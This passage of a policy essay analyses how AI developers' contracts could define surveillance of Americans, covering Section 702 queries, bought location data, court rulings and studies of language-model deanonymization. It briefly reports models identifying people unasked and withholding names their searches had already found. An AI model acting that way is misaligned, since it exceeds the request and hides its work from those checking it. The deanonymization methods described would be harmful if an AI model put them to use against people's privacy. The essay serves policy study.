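The FISC's secret opinion of 17 March 2026 apparently deals with similar tools. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress and the *New York Times* obtained. *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, which the outlet could not confirm. According to that account, the court found that narrowing a foreigner's results to an American's messages turns the search into a US-person query, and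 it ordered the agencies to rebuild their tools. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, writes that the NSA and CIA use such tools too, so their totals for 2025 may also be incomplete.

The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the opinion by 15 May, and it refused, according to Wyden (2026), in a letter of 3 June. Citing a written question from Senator Alex Padilla, *Senators* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the parts of the opinion that limit its filters. So the definition could change again, and the public might not find out for some time.

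### One instruction, 100,000 people

Suppose a database holds messages from 100,000 Americans who have been in contact with foreign targets. An analyst tells a model to rank these people by how likely each is to be working for a foreign government and to report the top 50. The purpose is proper because this is ordinary counterintelligence work. How many US-person queries has the analyst run?

| What the software does | US-person queries |
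|---|---|
| Searches for each of the 100,000 names | 100,000 |
| Retrieves the foreign targets' mail, then selects each American in turn and reads that person's messages | Up to 100,000, by the Justice Department's 2025 reasoning |
| Retrieves the same mail, reads it straight through and sorts the people in it | Arguably none |
| Searches for a topic, such as "embassy", and ranks everyone who turns up | Arguably none, though it is one ordinary query |

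The third row is the most troubling. When the FISC discussed the participants filter in March 2025, it distinguished selecting people in order to read their messages from "merely" sorting earlier results, and a ranking is a kind of sorting. The analyst's instruction also contains no term that identifies a particular American. Many AI search systems find text by comparing numerical representations of its meaning and the question's meaning, so there may be no keyword or identifier to log.

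If the ranking counts as 100,000 searches, the analyst needs a factual basis for each person. He doesn't have one, because he is asking the model to find out whom to suspect, so the ranking is forbidden. If it counts as no searches, he needs no approval and leaves no record of having searched for an American. The first count would make the FBI's published total for the year more than 13 times larger than in 2025, while the second would leave it unchanged.

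Existing safeguards also work badly at this scale. Even a 98.66% compliance rate would leave 1,340 improper searches for 100,000 people. The oversight board's plan for court approval was practical because most searches return nothing, but in a ranking every search returns something, since the database contains messages from everyone on the list.

Wyden (2026) warned in April that the government could use AI to sift huge amounts of data and pick out Americans for warrantless searches. The ranking goes further, because the model reads the mail of all 100,000 before it picks out the 50 Americans.

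### What a use clause must say

Goitein wants Congress to define a query as any search meant to find or open a US person's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". A developer can do something similar in a contract without waiting for Congress. Its clause shouldn't depend on the word "query" at all, because the FBI used the participants filter for about ten years before the Justice Department decided that the word applied. It also has to count people, since one instruction can cover any number of them:

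> The customer may not use the model to search for, pick out, compare, score or profile individual US persons in data the customer holds, whether or not the law treats this as a query. Each person the model assesses counts separately, even if the customer gives only one instruction and the output omits that person. The customer may assess a person if a court order names that person, if the person consents, or if the customer needs to prevent an imminent threat to life. The customer may also assess a person to warn them of a threat, but may not use the results against them. For every exception, the customer must record specific facts it had about the person before it used the model.

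The 300 summaries would be a breach unless an exception covered each name. The ranking would count as 100,000 breaches, including one for each of the 99,950 people whose names the analyst never sees. The analyst could still ask for a summary of Viktor's inbox, because the model would be assessing Viktor, but could not ask which of his American friends looks most suspicious.

Because the clause says "individual", it doesn't restrict searches for companies or power plants, which account for many of the cases agencies cite when they defend US-person queries. The exception for warnings covers human victims, such as people on a foreign hit squad's list. That exception needs limits because the analyst who searched for 19,000 campaign donors could have called that search protective too. Under this clause, he could have searched only for the few donors with a known connection to foreign influence.

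The clause has its most serious drawbacks in the case of the Detroit phone number. The FBI couldn't ask the model about the person who answers unless it had a court order or there was a real emergency, though current law would let an agent search for the number with internal approval. The clause would in effect impose by contract a warrant rule that Congress has declined to impose by law, and the FBI might well refuse to sign the contract.

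A developer that wanted the FBI as a customer could offer a weaker version, in which a lawyer's approval replaces the court order but the agency must still have specific facts about each person. For a search on a single name, this adds little to the 2024 law. It would still prohibit the ranking if the agency must have those facts before the model starts. Otherwise, the analyst could also have the model write 100,000 plausible justifications.

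## Is buying or combining available data surveillance?

An intelligence agency can learn a lot about Dana without reading her email by buying a record of where her phone has been. If it used that record to trace her movements around Ohio for a year, most people would call that surveillance. Under the agencies' own rules, though, the record usually counts as "publicly available information" because anyone with enough money could buy it. Purchases like this were Amodei's main example of surveillance that is legal only because the law hasn't caught up.

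### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose Dana installs a free weather app and gives it access to her location. The app may contain ready-made code from another company, which sends her location to that company. Advertising can also expose her details, because an automated auction often decides which advert she sees in an app, and bidders can receive information about her phone. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, gather data from sources like these and combine it with public records and data from shop loyalty cards and web browsing. They don't get the data from Dana directly, so she probably doesn't know who they are.

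The fullest public account of what agencies do with such data is a report that outside advisers wrote for the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2022). It describes, for example, how the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) paid another agency to buy location data from smartphones around the world. The seller didn't separate American phones from foreign ones, so the DIA did, and put the American data in a separate database. Analysts could search that database only with approval from the DIA's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. In January 2021 the DIA told Congress that it had given permission five times in two and a half years.

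Five permissions could still involve many people, because a single search for every phone near a courthouse on a given afternoon could cover thousands of Americans.

Law enforcement agencies buy location data as well. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists as buyers the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Homeland Security and two of the department's agencies, the Secret Service and Customs and Border Protection. At a Senate hearing in 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys commercially available information. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* takes this to include location data, though the words it quotes don't mention location. According to My Privacy Blog, Patel also said the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and had produced "some valuable intelligence".

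### Why agencies say they need no warrant

Executive Order 12333 requires agencies' rules to let them collect publicly available information about Americans. The Pentagon and the CIA define this to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". CIA staff must also use the least intrusive technique that will work, and the agency's rules put public information in the least intrusive category. ODNI's advisers concluded that the rules in effect encourage agencies to buy data instead of getting it in other ways. A purchased bulk file with a year of Dana's movements can therefore rank as less intrusive than a narrow request aimed at one suspect.

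The main legal challenge to this view is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over a week of Timothy Carpenter's location records without a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. The Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to phone location records. It reasoned that they reveal far more than bank records do, and that people don't really choose to share them, since it is hard to live without a phone. Obtaining the records was therefore a search, which generally requires a warrant.

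In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had used a warrant to get Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of someone's movements was too little to count as a search. Five justices disagreed, and a sixth, Neil Gorsuch, reached the same result for different reasons. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

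Neither case was about buying data, and the majority opinion in *Chatrie* doesn't mention purchases. In 2021 the DIA told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for them. ODNI's advisers took no position on whether this was right, but they suggested four theories that might support it:

1. Some commercial data, such as maps, involves nobody's privacy.
2. Some personal data falls outside *Carpenter*, so the third-party doctrine still applies to it.
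3. Intelligence work has special needs that *Carpenter* doesn't cover.
4. The company shares the right to control the data and can consent to hand it over, much as one flatmate can let the police into a shared flat.

The theory about maps is correct but doesn't help with Dana's location history. *Chatrie* greatly weakened the third-party theory for phone locations, because the majority wrote that people don't share private information in the relevant sense just by using their phones in ordinary ways. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* concludes that courts should now ask whether a user meant a company to have the data or only to look after it. The special-needs theory survives, since both cases were ordinary criminal investigations.

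The dispute over purchases will probably be mostly about consent. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", which helps the government, because a buyer doesn't demand anything. Elsewhere it refers to police "accessing" or "acquiring" the data, which helps the critics. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch cites Jake Laperruque, who compares an agency that buys location data to police who pay a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The analogy answers the consent argument well, because a landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's home. It is weaker against the argument that the data is publicly available, because brokers sell location data widely and even foreign governments can buy it, whereas landlords don't sell keys that way.

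In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) questions the common assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. He reports that some government bodies have concluded that it does apply, but that most treat buying as a valid way around it. ODNI has said in writing that intelligence agencies will use the parts of FISA that require probable cause when they collect persistent location data. If purchases are exempt, an agency would need a judge's approval to make a phone company hand over a month of a person's movements, but could buy a year of them without it.

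Congress could end the argument by banning such purchases, but it hasn't. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Wyden and other reformers have also backed a broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, that would restrict purchases. The renewal of Section 702, still under negotiation in early December 2026, is the obvious place to add a ban.

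### The agencies' own rules on bought data

The advisers finished their report in January 2022, and the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, released a declassified version in June 2023 (ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023)). The advisers found that the agencies didn't know what data they were buying. Earlier attempts to find out from purchasing records had failed, so the advisers' first recommendation was to catalogue the data. They also recommended common standards for buying data and stricter handling of sensitive data.

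The advisers argued that the old view of public information no longer made sense. In 1981, the year of Executive Order 12333, people knew that phone books and newspapers were public, and they could ask for an unlisted number. Now hardly anyone can keep their information out of data brokers' files. The advisers noted that an agency could use this data to identify everyone who attended a protest.

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) adopted much of this advice. It defines "Sensitive CAI" as purchased data that contains a substantial volume of Americans' personal information, or more than a trivial amount about things like their health, religion or daily routines. Before obtaining such data, an agency must assess its legal authority, the privacy risks and whether the data is worth those risks. The head of the agency, or a suitably senior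 delegate, must approve.

Nobody outside the agency has to approve, however, and the framework binds only intelligence agencies, so most police and border agencies can ignore it. It forbids adverse action against people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, so an agency with a second reason could still act against them. The framework could also change quickly, or disappear while a developer's contract still relied on it. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* records an amendment in February 2025. In March 2026 ODNI's *Policies* page still listed the framework, but noted that the office was reviewing its policies for compliance with "Executive direction".

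### How harmless records add up

Suppose an agency buys four facts about a phone. It spends most nights at one address in Ohio and most weekdays at an insurance office. It has been to a hospital's cardiac ward eleven times since March, and last Saturday it was at a union meeting. None of these facts is much of a secret, since the neighbours of the phone's owner, Dana, know where she lives and her colleagues know where she works. But by combining them, the agency can identify her and infer that someone close to her probably has heart trouble and that she may be organising her workplace.

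The government accepts a version of the aggregation argument. ODNI (2024) wrote that data people often don't consider especially sensitive can raise significant privacy concerns once someone combines and analyses it with sophisticated tools.

The argument rests partly on how few facts it takes to identify someone. Suppose a postal district has 10,000 residents. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and 80 birth years give 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations. If each resident were equally likely to have any combination, about 84% of them would share theirs with nobody else in the district. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Location is even more revealing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which four points in space and time singled out 95%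 of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Removing names from a location file therefore does little to hide who is in it. In 2019 the *New York Times* took minutes to start identifying people in a file of 12 million phones, and it followed President Trump's movements by tracking a member of his Secret Service detail.

The usual objection to treating aggregation as surveillance is that it has no natural threshold. If reading one newspaper article about Dana is fine, it's hard to say why reading the tenth should be surveillance. Gorsuch raised a similar problem in *Chatrie*, asking why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer could follow that person for two hours without a warrant. The Court's answer in *Carpenter* was mainly that police couldn't afford to follow everyone, so people could reasonably expect that nobody had a complete record of their movements.

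The majority in *Chatrie* avoided setting a threshold by protecting even two hours of location data. If the limit were six hours, it asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? A developer that banned only "comprehensive" profiles would face the same kind of problem, because a customer could have the model write Dana's profile in five separate parts.

### What language models add

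Lermen and colleagues tested whether models make it cheaper to identify anonymous writers. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an agency could try to name 10,000 anonymous critics for $10,000 to $40,000.

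For a larger test, the researchers built a process in four steps. A model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, software finds the most similar profiles, a model picks the best match, and a final step scores how confident the match is. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They measured recall, the share of people the process correctly matched, when they set it so cautiously that 99% of its answers were right:

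| Method | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 4.4% |
| Similarity search plus a model that reasons about the candidates | 45.1% |

Another of their experiments directly supports the aggregation argument. They took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles. With 90% of its answers correct, the process matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

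Language models help less with identifying people when the data is already tidy. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. With eight slightly inaccurate ratings per person, the old algorithm found the right record out of 1,000 about 98% of the time, which left a model little room to improve. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the algorithm, but Claude 4.5 managed only 53%. An agency with a year of precise phone locations probably doesn't need a language model to work out who owns the phone. It would gain more from a model that could read what the owner has written and connect it with other data about them.

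Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes identify people without being asked. When the researchers gave Claude 4.5 an anonymous dataset and a named one and asked for an innocent analysis, it linked the anonymous data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A ban on "deliberate" identification might not cover this, since the user never asked for a name.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person who had discussed their life publicly on Reddit. The best models named just over 47% of the people. Without web search, three models still named between 15% and 28%, using only what they had learned in training. Wen and Li then tried defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. After software masked the names of people and places, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Telling the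 models to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, which a developer checking only the final answers would miss.

None of these experiments shows that a government uses models this way, and none used brokers' location files or intelligence databases. The people in them were also easier to find than most, since many had published their identities. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for people who try hard to stay anonymous. But an agency has data the researchers didn't, so its results could be better.

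Large searches can also produce many false matches. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 anonymous accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people in its files. If a model correctly names half of those 1,000 and wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 99,000, the agency gets 500 right names and 990 wrong ones. The agency could require the model to be more confident before accepting a match. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, a cautious setting found about 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers were correct, even when only one account in 10,000 had a match. But an agency doesn't know in advance how rare matches are, so it may not know how cautious to be.

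### What OpenAI's two phrases cover

OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information". The March amendment refers to "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two phrases cover different things:

| Data about an American | "Private information" | "Commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
|---|---|---|
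| Location history from a broker | Disputed, since agencies class it as publicly available | Yes |
| Bought location history without names | Disputed | Yes, if "identifiable" includes records that someone could trace to a person |
| Tax records from another agency | Yes | No |
| Public social media posts that anyone can read free | Probably not | No |
| A stolen customer list that a hacker has posted online | Probably | No |

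The March phrase clearly covers purchased data, and it covers data passed between agencies fairly well. The DIA paid another agency to buy data for it, but that data was still commercially acquired. The phrase doesn't cover records that the government gathered itself, such as tax returns or border crossings, which a model could combine just as easily.

Data outside the March phrase isn't automatically permitted. The amendment bars deliberate tracking of Americans, "including" through purchased data, so purchased data is only one example of what it covers. An agency that had a model follow a protester's public posts for six months might breach the amendment even if it bought no data. But the agency's lawyers would reply that reading public posts isn't surveillance, and the amendment settles that argument only for purchased data.

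The word "identifiable" needs a definition too. A seller can call a file anonymous after replacing names with numbers, but a model may be able to restore the names in minutes. A developer could copy the better test in ODNI's framework, which is whether data is traceable to a specific American "either through the dataset itself or by correlating the dataset with other available information".

### Research that few people object to

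The simplest response, a ban on using models to compile information about Americans from any source, would be a mistake because compiling information about people is a large part of many respectable jobs. Journalists trace the owners of shell companies, banks check whether customers are under sanctions, and a congressional aide may want a page on each witness at a hearing.

Agencies do a lot of this too. The DIA has sought social media reports on people applying for security clearances. The Department of Homeland Security uses a database of academic papers to find foreign researchers in the United States with undisclosed links to their countries' militaries. ODNI's advisers say bought location data can also help the NSA check that a Section 702 target is abroad. If the NSA bought data showing that Viktor's phone had moved from Cyprus to Texas, it would have to stop targeting him. A ban on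 bought data could therefore leave more people in the United States under surveillance by mistake.

Supporters of more government buying also point out that rivals have access to the same data. A 2022 panel at SCSP, a think tank focused on competition with China, urged the intelligence agencies to make much better use of public and commercial information (SCSP (2022)). According to the advisers, the agencies believe they would be at a significant disadvantage without some access. But the value of the data is also a reason for limits. The Record quotes Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, as saying that if the agency had collected some of this information by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe".

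A ban should therefore depend on what the model produces, not on whether somebody paid for the data. It also has to reach beyond data the customer holds, because an agency could have a model search a broker's website or the open web and never store the results. One possible wording is:

> The customer may not use the model to combine records about a US person into a profile of that person's movements, relationships, beliefs, health or private life, or to identify the US person behind an anonymous record or account. This ban covers information from any source, including information that is public, bought or received from another agency. It also covers records without names if they could be traced to a person by combining them with other information. The customer may research what people have done in a public or business role, produce statistics that do not single anyone out, and use location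 data to check whether a foreign target is in the United States. It may also do research that the person has consented to or that a court order naming that person authorises.

Having the model join the four facts about Dana's phone would by itself breach this clause, even if the agency bought two, found one on a public website and got the last from the tax authorities. The model could count the phones at a protest but not trace them to their owners' homes. The congressional aide could have the page on each witness, as long as it covered only their public work and left out their marriages. Clearance checks could go ahead because applicants consent to them.

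Anonymous accounts are the hardest case. Suppose a military analyst thinks that Russian intelligence runs a popular account that claims to belong to a grandmother in Iowa. The analyst can't know whether the clause protects the account's owner without finding out who that is. The rule could let the agency identify the owner only when it has specific evidence that the account is foreign, such as payments from Moscow or a known Russian server. The agency would sometimes identify someone the clause protects by mistake, and would then have to stop and delete what it had found. Without such evidence, it would have to leave the account anonymous, and some Russian accounts would go unidentified.

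## Who counts as domestic, and how many people make surveillance "mass"?

An anonymous account that posts about American politics may belong to a US citizen in Iowa, a US citizen in Lisbon or a Russian student in Iowa. A ban on domestic surveillance might protect all three or only one, depending on what "domestic" means. Anthropic has used two phrases. Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance", while the company's March 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon refers to "surveillance of Americans en masse" (quoted in Wittes 2026, *The Situation*). The Russian student is in the United States but isn't American, so the first phrase may protect him and the second may not.

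### Three meanings of "domestic"

Section 702 applies three versions of "domestic" at once. It protects US persons wherever they are, including companies incorporated in the United States. It also protects everyone inside the country. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), a public booklet by the intelligence agencies, says they may not target anyone there, "regardless of nationality". The third version covers messages: the NSA may not intentionally acquire one if it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States.

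A developer that chose only one of these versions would leave some people out:

| Person | US persons anywhere | Anyone inside the US | Messages with both ends in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana in Ohio, emailing Viktor in Cyprus | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Dana's brother, a US citizen in Toronto, emailing Dana | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A nursing student in Ohio on a visa, texting a classmate there | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
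| An undocumented roofer in Texas, phoning his mother in Honduras | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |

The rule about messages is much too narrow for a developer's ban, because it leaves out every message between an American and a foreigner abroad. A rule based on location works better, but it leaves out Dana's brother, who is in Toronto. The requirement for a court order to target him there lapsed in June 2026, so a contract that protects him matters more now.

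The nursing student has only some of the protections a US person has. The agencies can't target her under Section 702 while she is in Ohio. But because she isn't a US person, an FBI agent can search the stored messages for her name without the approval and written reasons that a search for Dana would require, and the search wouldn't count toward the FBI's published total of US-person queries. The agencies may also have searched for her before she arrived, since the Congressional Research Service notes that Section 702 allowed queries to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States.

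OpenAI's amended contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Adding "nationals" mainly extends this protection to people from American Samoa, who are US nationals but not automatically citizens, and it still leaves out the student and the roofer.

Some people also use "domestic" to describe where the collection happens. Section 702's targets are abroad, but the companies that hand over the data are American. The Congressional Research Service describes it as "programmatic domestic electronic surveillance", and the headline of Sledge's article calls it "Domestic Spy Powers". The agencies reply in their booklet that the law permits no warrantless surveillance of Americans. Much of this disagreement is about whether "domestic" should refer to Viktor, to Dana or to the server that holds their emails.

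### When nobody knows who someone is

The agencies handle doubts about nationality with presumptions. Under the NSA's *Section 702 Targeting Procedures* (2023), analysts presume that someone is not a US person if they reasonably believe that person is abroad or don't know where the person is. Analysts drop this presumption if they identify the person as American or the circumstances give them good reason to think so. But the NSA presumes that anyone who has ever held a green card is still a US person until it has evidence that the status has ended.

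The presumption covers only nationality. Analysts must separately find evidence that the target is abroad and record its source. *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026), by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, warns that Americans can still become targets if they use a VPN or Tor, which can make someone in Ohio appear to be in Romania. If the NSA finds it has made this mistake, it must stop collecting without delay and report the error within five business days.

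This is a fairly reasonable way to handle doubt about one target, but it works much less well when a model processes people in large numbers. Suppose an agency has a million accounts whose owners it can't identify, and 3% of them belong to Americans. If the agency presumes that an owner is foreign, it has a 97% chance of being right about any one account, but across all of them it will be wrong 30,000 times. It could know this in advance without knowing which accounts belong to Americans. A developer could let a customer use the presumption for individual targets but require a sample-based estimate of how many Americans are in a large group before the model analyses it.

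### Police and immigration agencies

Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 govern intelligence work. City police forces and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) mostly work under other laws, so copying OpenAI's list of intelligence rules into a police contract would add very little. The term "US person" is also a poor fit for these agencies. The federal wiretap statute that binds the police protects people in the United States whatever their nationality. Immigration officers are mostly looking for people who are not US persons, so a ban that protected only US persons would exclude nearly everyone they track.

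Citizens can come to an immigration agency's attention too. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* cites a *New York Times* report that the Department of Homeland Security sent subpoenas to Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information on users who had criticised ICE. Agencies can often issue such subpoenas without a judge's approval.

Wittes concedes that his proposal for the Pentagon wouldn't stop ICE from using Claude to find and round up migrants, and he thinks no contract with the military could. He would rather Anthropic refused to sell to ICE, with which it reportedly has no contracts. But the military could still run the model on ICE's behalf. A contract could prevent this by barring the military from doing for another agency anything it couldn't do for itself, but only if the limits on the military's own use protected migrants.

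### Is Section 702 mass surveillance?

Wittes points out that "mass surveillance" isn't a term of art in American surveillance law. The nearest official term is "bulk collection". President Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) defines it as the authorised collection of large quantities of signals intelligence "without the use of discriminants", such as specific identifiers or selection terms. Signals intelligence is mostly what agencies learn from intercepting communications.

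The phone records programme collected data in bulk in this sense, but Section 702 does not, because each acquisition starts with a selector such as Viktor's address. ODNI states that agencies must make a separate targeting decision for each selector and that "bulk collection is not permitted". Three analysts review each proposed target before approval, and the Justice Department checks the decisions afterwards.

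Critics think the number of targets and the low standard for choosing them matter more than the selectors. Restore the Fourth also objects that no judge approves individual targets. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) lists people the agencies could in some circumstances target under the definition of foreign intelligence, including journalists, protesters and a scientist who follows fish migration. EFF (2014) called the NSA's scanning of internet cables "mass collection" and compared it to general warrants, the open-ended search powers that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prohibit. But EFF also argued that Section 702 does not, on its face, authorise bulk collection. The NSA has since stopped collecting messages that merely mention a target.

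The government is right about what its own term means, since a selector does keep out the messages of people who have no contact with a target. But "targeted" describes how the agency picks messages, and a reader can infer very little from it about how many people the collection affects. If each of 350,000 targets exchanged messages with 20 people, with no overlap, the agencies would hold messages from 7 million people besides the targets without any bulk collection. Copying every message sent from an island of 20,000 people would be bulk collection, though it would affect far fewer people.

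A developer that borrowed the order's definition would inherit several other problems:

- Because the definition covers only "authorized" collection, a rogue programme would fall outside it.
- The order gives examples of discriminants but never defines the word, so an agency might argue that "all messages in Bulgarian" is a selection term.
- A location file bought from a broker generally isn't signals intelligence.
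- The order's limits on bulk collection don't apply to unfiltered data that an agency uses only for the first technical phase of a targeted operation and then deletes.

An agency might try to use that last exception for the model that reads ten million messages overnight and keeps ten.

The order does set some useful limits. Agencies must prefer targeted collection, and may collect in bulk only when they can't reasonably get the necessary information any other way. They may use what they collect in bulk for only six purposes, such as countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. But the President can add purposes, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

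### What the European court accepted

After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that British intelligence was tapping internet cables, a group of campaigners and journalists took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights. The government openly defended the programme as bulk interception, and the court's most senior panel, the Grand Chamber, gave judgment in May 2021. *Bulk Surveillance* (Ní Loideáin, 2021) describes bulk interception as monitoring the private communications of "vast numbers (perhaps millions)" of people. That description is based on how many people are monitored, whereas the American order's test is whether anyone used a selector.

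Milford (2021), a barrister, explains that the judges considered bulk interception compatible in principle with the European Convention on Human Rights. They gave governments wide discretion over whether to use it but less over the safeguards, which the judges assessed against eight criteria.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as a process that becomes more intrusive as it goes on. An agency first intercepts and briefly stores a mass of messages, then applies selectors to them. Analysts examine the results, which the agency then keeps, uses or shares. The court required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning protection at every stage.

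The British system failed in three main ways. Nobody independent of the government approved the interception. Officials applying for a warrant didn't have to list the categories of selectors they would use. Analysts could use a selector linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval. The court also found that the system violated journalists' right to protect their sources. Voorhoof (2021) notes that the UK had meanwhile updated its surveillance rules under a 2016 law.

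The applicants had wanted the court to condemn mass surveillance as such. Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021) still presents the judgment as a victory, because bulk programmes across Europe will now need independent approval in advance. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) is less enthusiastic and notes that the judgment no longer treats accessing the data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. By contrast, the New York appeals court called a search of stored messages a separate Fourth Amendment event in 2019.

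The stages are useful to a developer because an agency would probably use a language model mainly to select and examine messages, and the court thought the intrusion became more serious at those stages.

### Where could a developer draw the line?

The simplest test of whether surveillance is "mass" is the number of people surveilled. Suppose a contract forbids surveillance of more than 1,000 people in one task, and an agency wants profiles of 50,000. The agency could comply by running 50 tasks of 1,000 people each. It could also split those tasks among five contractors or spread them over a year. The limit therefore has to cover the total for all tasks with a common purpose, whoever runs them, over a fixed period. Even that total could be wrong if the agency profiled the same person twice, and correcting it would require a list of everyone profiled, which few agencies would give a developer.

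A count of people also doesn't show what share of a group is under surveillance. The analyst's list of 300 Americans is well below 1,000, but if 320 people went to a protest and the list names 300 of them, the government has a file on almost everyone who was there.

Under a test based on individual suspicion, an agency would need specific facts about each person it watches. Surveillance of the protesters would pass only if the agency knew more about each of them than that they had attended. But Wittes thinks a ban on all surveillance without individual grounds would be too broad. It would cover cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with those of known terrorists, and perhaps records of disease outbreaks. It would also cover a police officer who looks up his ex-wife for no good reason, which is an abuse but not mass surveillance. Yet an agency with specific facts about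 40,000 people who each gave money to a suspect charity could watch all of them and still pass the test, though many people would reasonably call that mass surveillance.

A coverage test would measure the share of a population that the surveillance reaches. It comes closest to capturing Amodei's fear, quoted in *Transformer*, of "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", because a model would have to assess everybody to make that list, including the people it left off. The difficulty is choosing the population. Profiles of 6,000 people cover 75% of a town of 8,000 but only 0.05% of Ohio, and an agency's lawyer will naturally prefer the statewide figure. The test also needs a minimum number of people, since checking all four members of a household gives 100% coverage.

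Wittes' own proposal combines several of these ideas. He would bar Claude from covert intelligence gathering, without a warrant or other legal process, that is meant to collect "bulk data on some large number of American nationals". Limiting the ban to covert gathering is a sensible way to handle the cameras and the disease records. But he doesn't define "large", and "nationals", read literally, would exclude green-card holders, which he may not have intended. He would also limit the ban to acquiring data, because he thinks Anthropic shouldn't regulate how the government handles what it has lawfully obtained. On that view, the analyst's summaries would be allowed whether there were 300 or 300,000 of them.

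### Should the ban protect foreigners too?

The legal case for leaving foreigners out of the ban is strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* reports that three federal appeals courts agree that a foreign target abroad, with no substantial connections to the United States, has no Fourth Amendment protection, even if the collection happens on American soil. There is also a political argument that a government can use what it learns from watching its own population to arrest its critics or win elections, but usually has much less power over people in other countries. Supporters of foreign intelligence would add that a ban protecting everyone would give up useful information without stopping other governments from spying.

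On the other side, Access Now's *PCLOB report fails to consider the rights of non-U.S. persons* (2014) calls foreigners the people "most frequently and egregiously affected" by Section 702. Viktor's email is as private to him as Dana's is to her. The United States can also act against people abroad by refusing them visas, sharing files on them with their own governments or, in wartime, bombing them.

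American policy already gives foreigners more privacy protection than the Constitution requires. Executive Order 14086 recognises that all people have legitimate privacy interests, whatever their nationality. Agencies may keep a foreigner's information only if they could keep comparable information about an American, and for no longer. They may not collect signals intelligence to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity or religion. People in countries that the Attorney General has approved can complain and have a special court review the result, without first proving that anyone collected their data. Any president can revoke these rules, because they were made by a president.

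The political argument is the best reason to have a separate ban on domestic surveillance, but it doesn't support limiting the ban to citizens and permanent residents. The government can arrest or deport the nursing student as easily as it can arrest Dana, and probably more easily. So "domestic" should include everyone in the country as well as US persons abroad. For foreigners elsewhere, a developer's contract could forbid surveillance for the same purposes the order forbids. An agency could then have the model read Viktor's inbox to find missile parts, but not to make a list of Cypriots who criticise American policy.

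A developer with customers in other countries also can't define "domestic" only in terms of the United States. The consultant in Mali who built dossiers with Claude would not have broken a ban that protected only people in America and US persons. For a foreign government, "domestic" has to mean that government's own country. Allies could still get around this if British analysts profiled Americans, American analysts profiled Britons, and the two exchanged results. The contract should therefore also forbid surveillance on a partner's behalf that the partner's own contract would prohibit.

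### A definition of both words

For an American agency, the definitions might read:

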